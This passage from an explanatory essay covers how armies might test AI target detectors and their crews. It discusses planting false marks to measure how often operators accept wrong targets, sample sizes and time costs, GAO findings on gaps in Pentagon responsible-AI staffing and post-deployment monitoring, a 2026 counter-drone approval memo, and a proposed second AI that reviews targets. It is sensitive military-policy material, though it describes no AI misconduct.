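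A joint test would avoid these problems. Crews would work normal shifts at their usual speed, with the real display, while testers planted false marks among the true ones. The false marks should come from the detector's own past errors and include civilian vehicles of models that the army also uses. Testers would count how many false marks the crews accepted. They should also count the true marks that crews rejected and the unmarked targets they overlooked, because a crew could avoid approving any wrongful attack by rejecting every mark.

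Such a test is slow when false marks appear at realistic rates. If crews reject all 60 false marks they see, testers can conclude that the acceptance rate is probably below 5%, but the rarer false marks are, the longer it takes to collect 60.

| Share of marks that are false | Marks to review to include 60 false ones | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 2 hours |
| 10% | 600 | 10 hours |
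| 1% | 6,000 | 100 hours |

A tester in a hurry will prefer the top row, but a crew that finds half the marks false will quickly become suspicious, and may relax again when it returns to a display that is right 99% of the time. The tester should also vary the 60 false marks and spread them across several crews, because one careful sergeant rejecting all 60 would not show that other operators would do the same.

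Airports already test bag screeners in a similar way. Software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. An army could do this safely in an exercise, but in a real operation a planted false target could get somebody killed unless the software removed it before anyone could act on it.

American law defines operational testing as a field test, in realistic combat conditions, of a system's fitness for use by typical military users, so planted marks could be part of tests that the Pentagon has to run anyway. The experiments at the Army's night-vision laboratory come fairly close to such a test, although they used simulated scenes and simplified marks. A limited web search found no public description of an armed force testing a fielded detector and its operators in this way, so it is unclear whether any does.

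### Staff and monitoring at the Pentagon

Tests on this scale need specialists, and the Pentagon is short of staff for the related work of overseeing responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on responsible AI in the military on 14 October 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the GAO found that the division overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

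The GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, some of which automatically identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of them had found risks in using their projects in operations, and four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects after deployment, though some projects were at an early stage and may still be monitored. Without monitoring, an army is unlikely to notice when a detector that passed its tests starts to fail somewhere new.

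ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing shortage and write a charter for the council. But officials had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised.

### The costs of waiting

Strict testing can also lead to deaths. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 on weapons that shoot down drones. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, and says that lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. It also allows interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth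 issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon later issued a corrected version, so some details may have changed.

The argument is strong for this kind of weapon, because soldiers without one may die in the next drone attack, while a false positive will often destroy only a friendly drone. The argument is weaker for a detector that marks people and vehicles. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. A rifle sight approved for shooting at drones should therefore need a separate review before soldiers use it against people. Testers also need to be careful about what they call low risk, since 100 trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 3%.

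Delaying a detector can also harm civilians. Suppose that crews without a detector make 30 wrongful attacks a month, and that a new detector would cut this to 20. Holding it back for six months of testing would result in 60 more wrongful attacks than fielding it immediately. If the detector would instead raise the number to 40, fielding it untested for six months would result in 60 more wrongful attacks than holding it back. The army cannot know which is true without some testing, but it could start with a few crews in the conditions it has tested, and expand as results come in.

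Raising the confidence threshold also has a drawback, because it hides some real targets. If these include rocket launchers, the stricter setting may harm civilians in the towns that the launchers fire at.

An essay in War on the Rocks accepts that armies cannot use AI at full speed and keep their present methods of review, but argues that safeguards need not always slow them down. It proposes a second AI system that would look for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each suggested target before a commander decides. To be useful, the second system would need evidence that the first had not used. The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Commanders might also come to rely on the second system, so testers would have to include it in the joint test.
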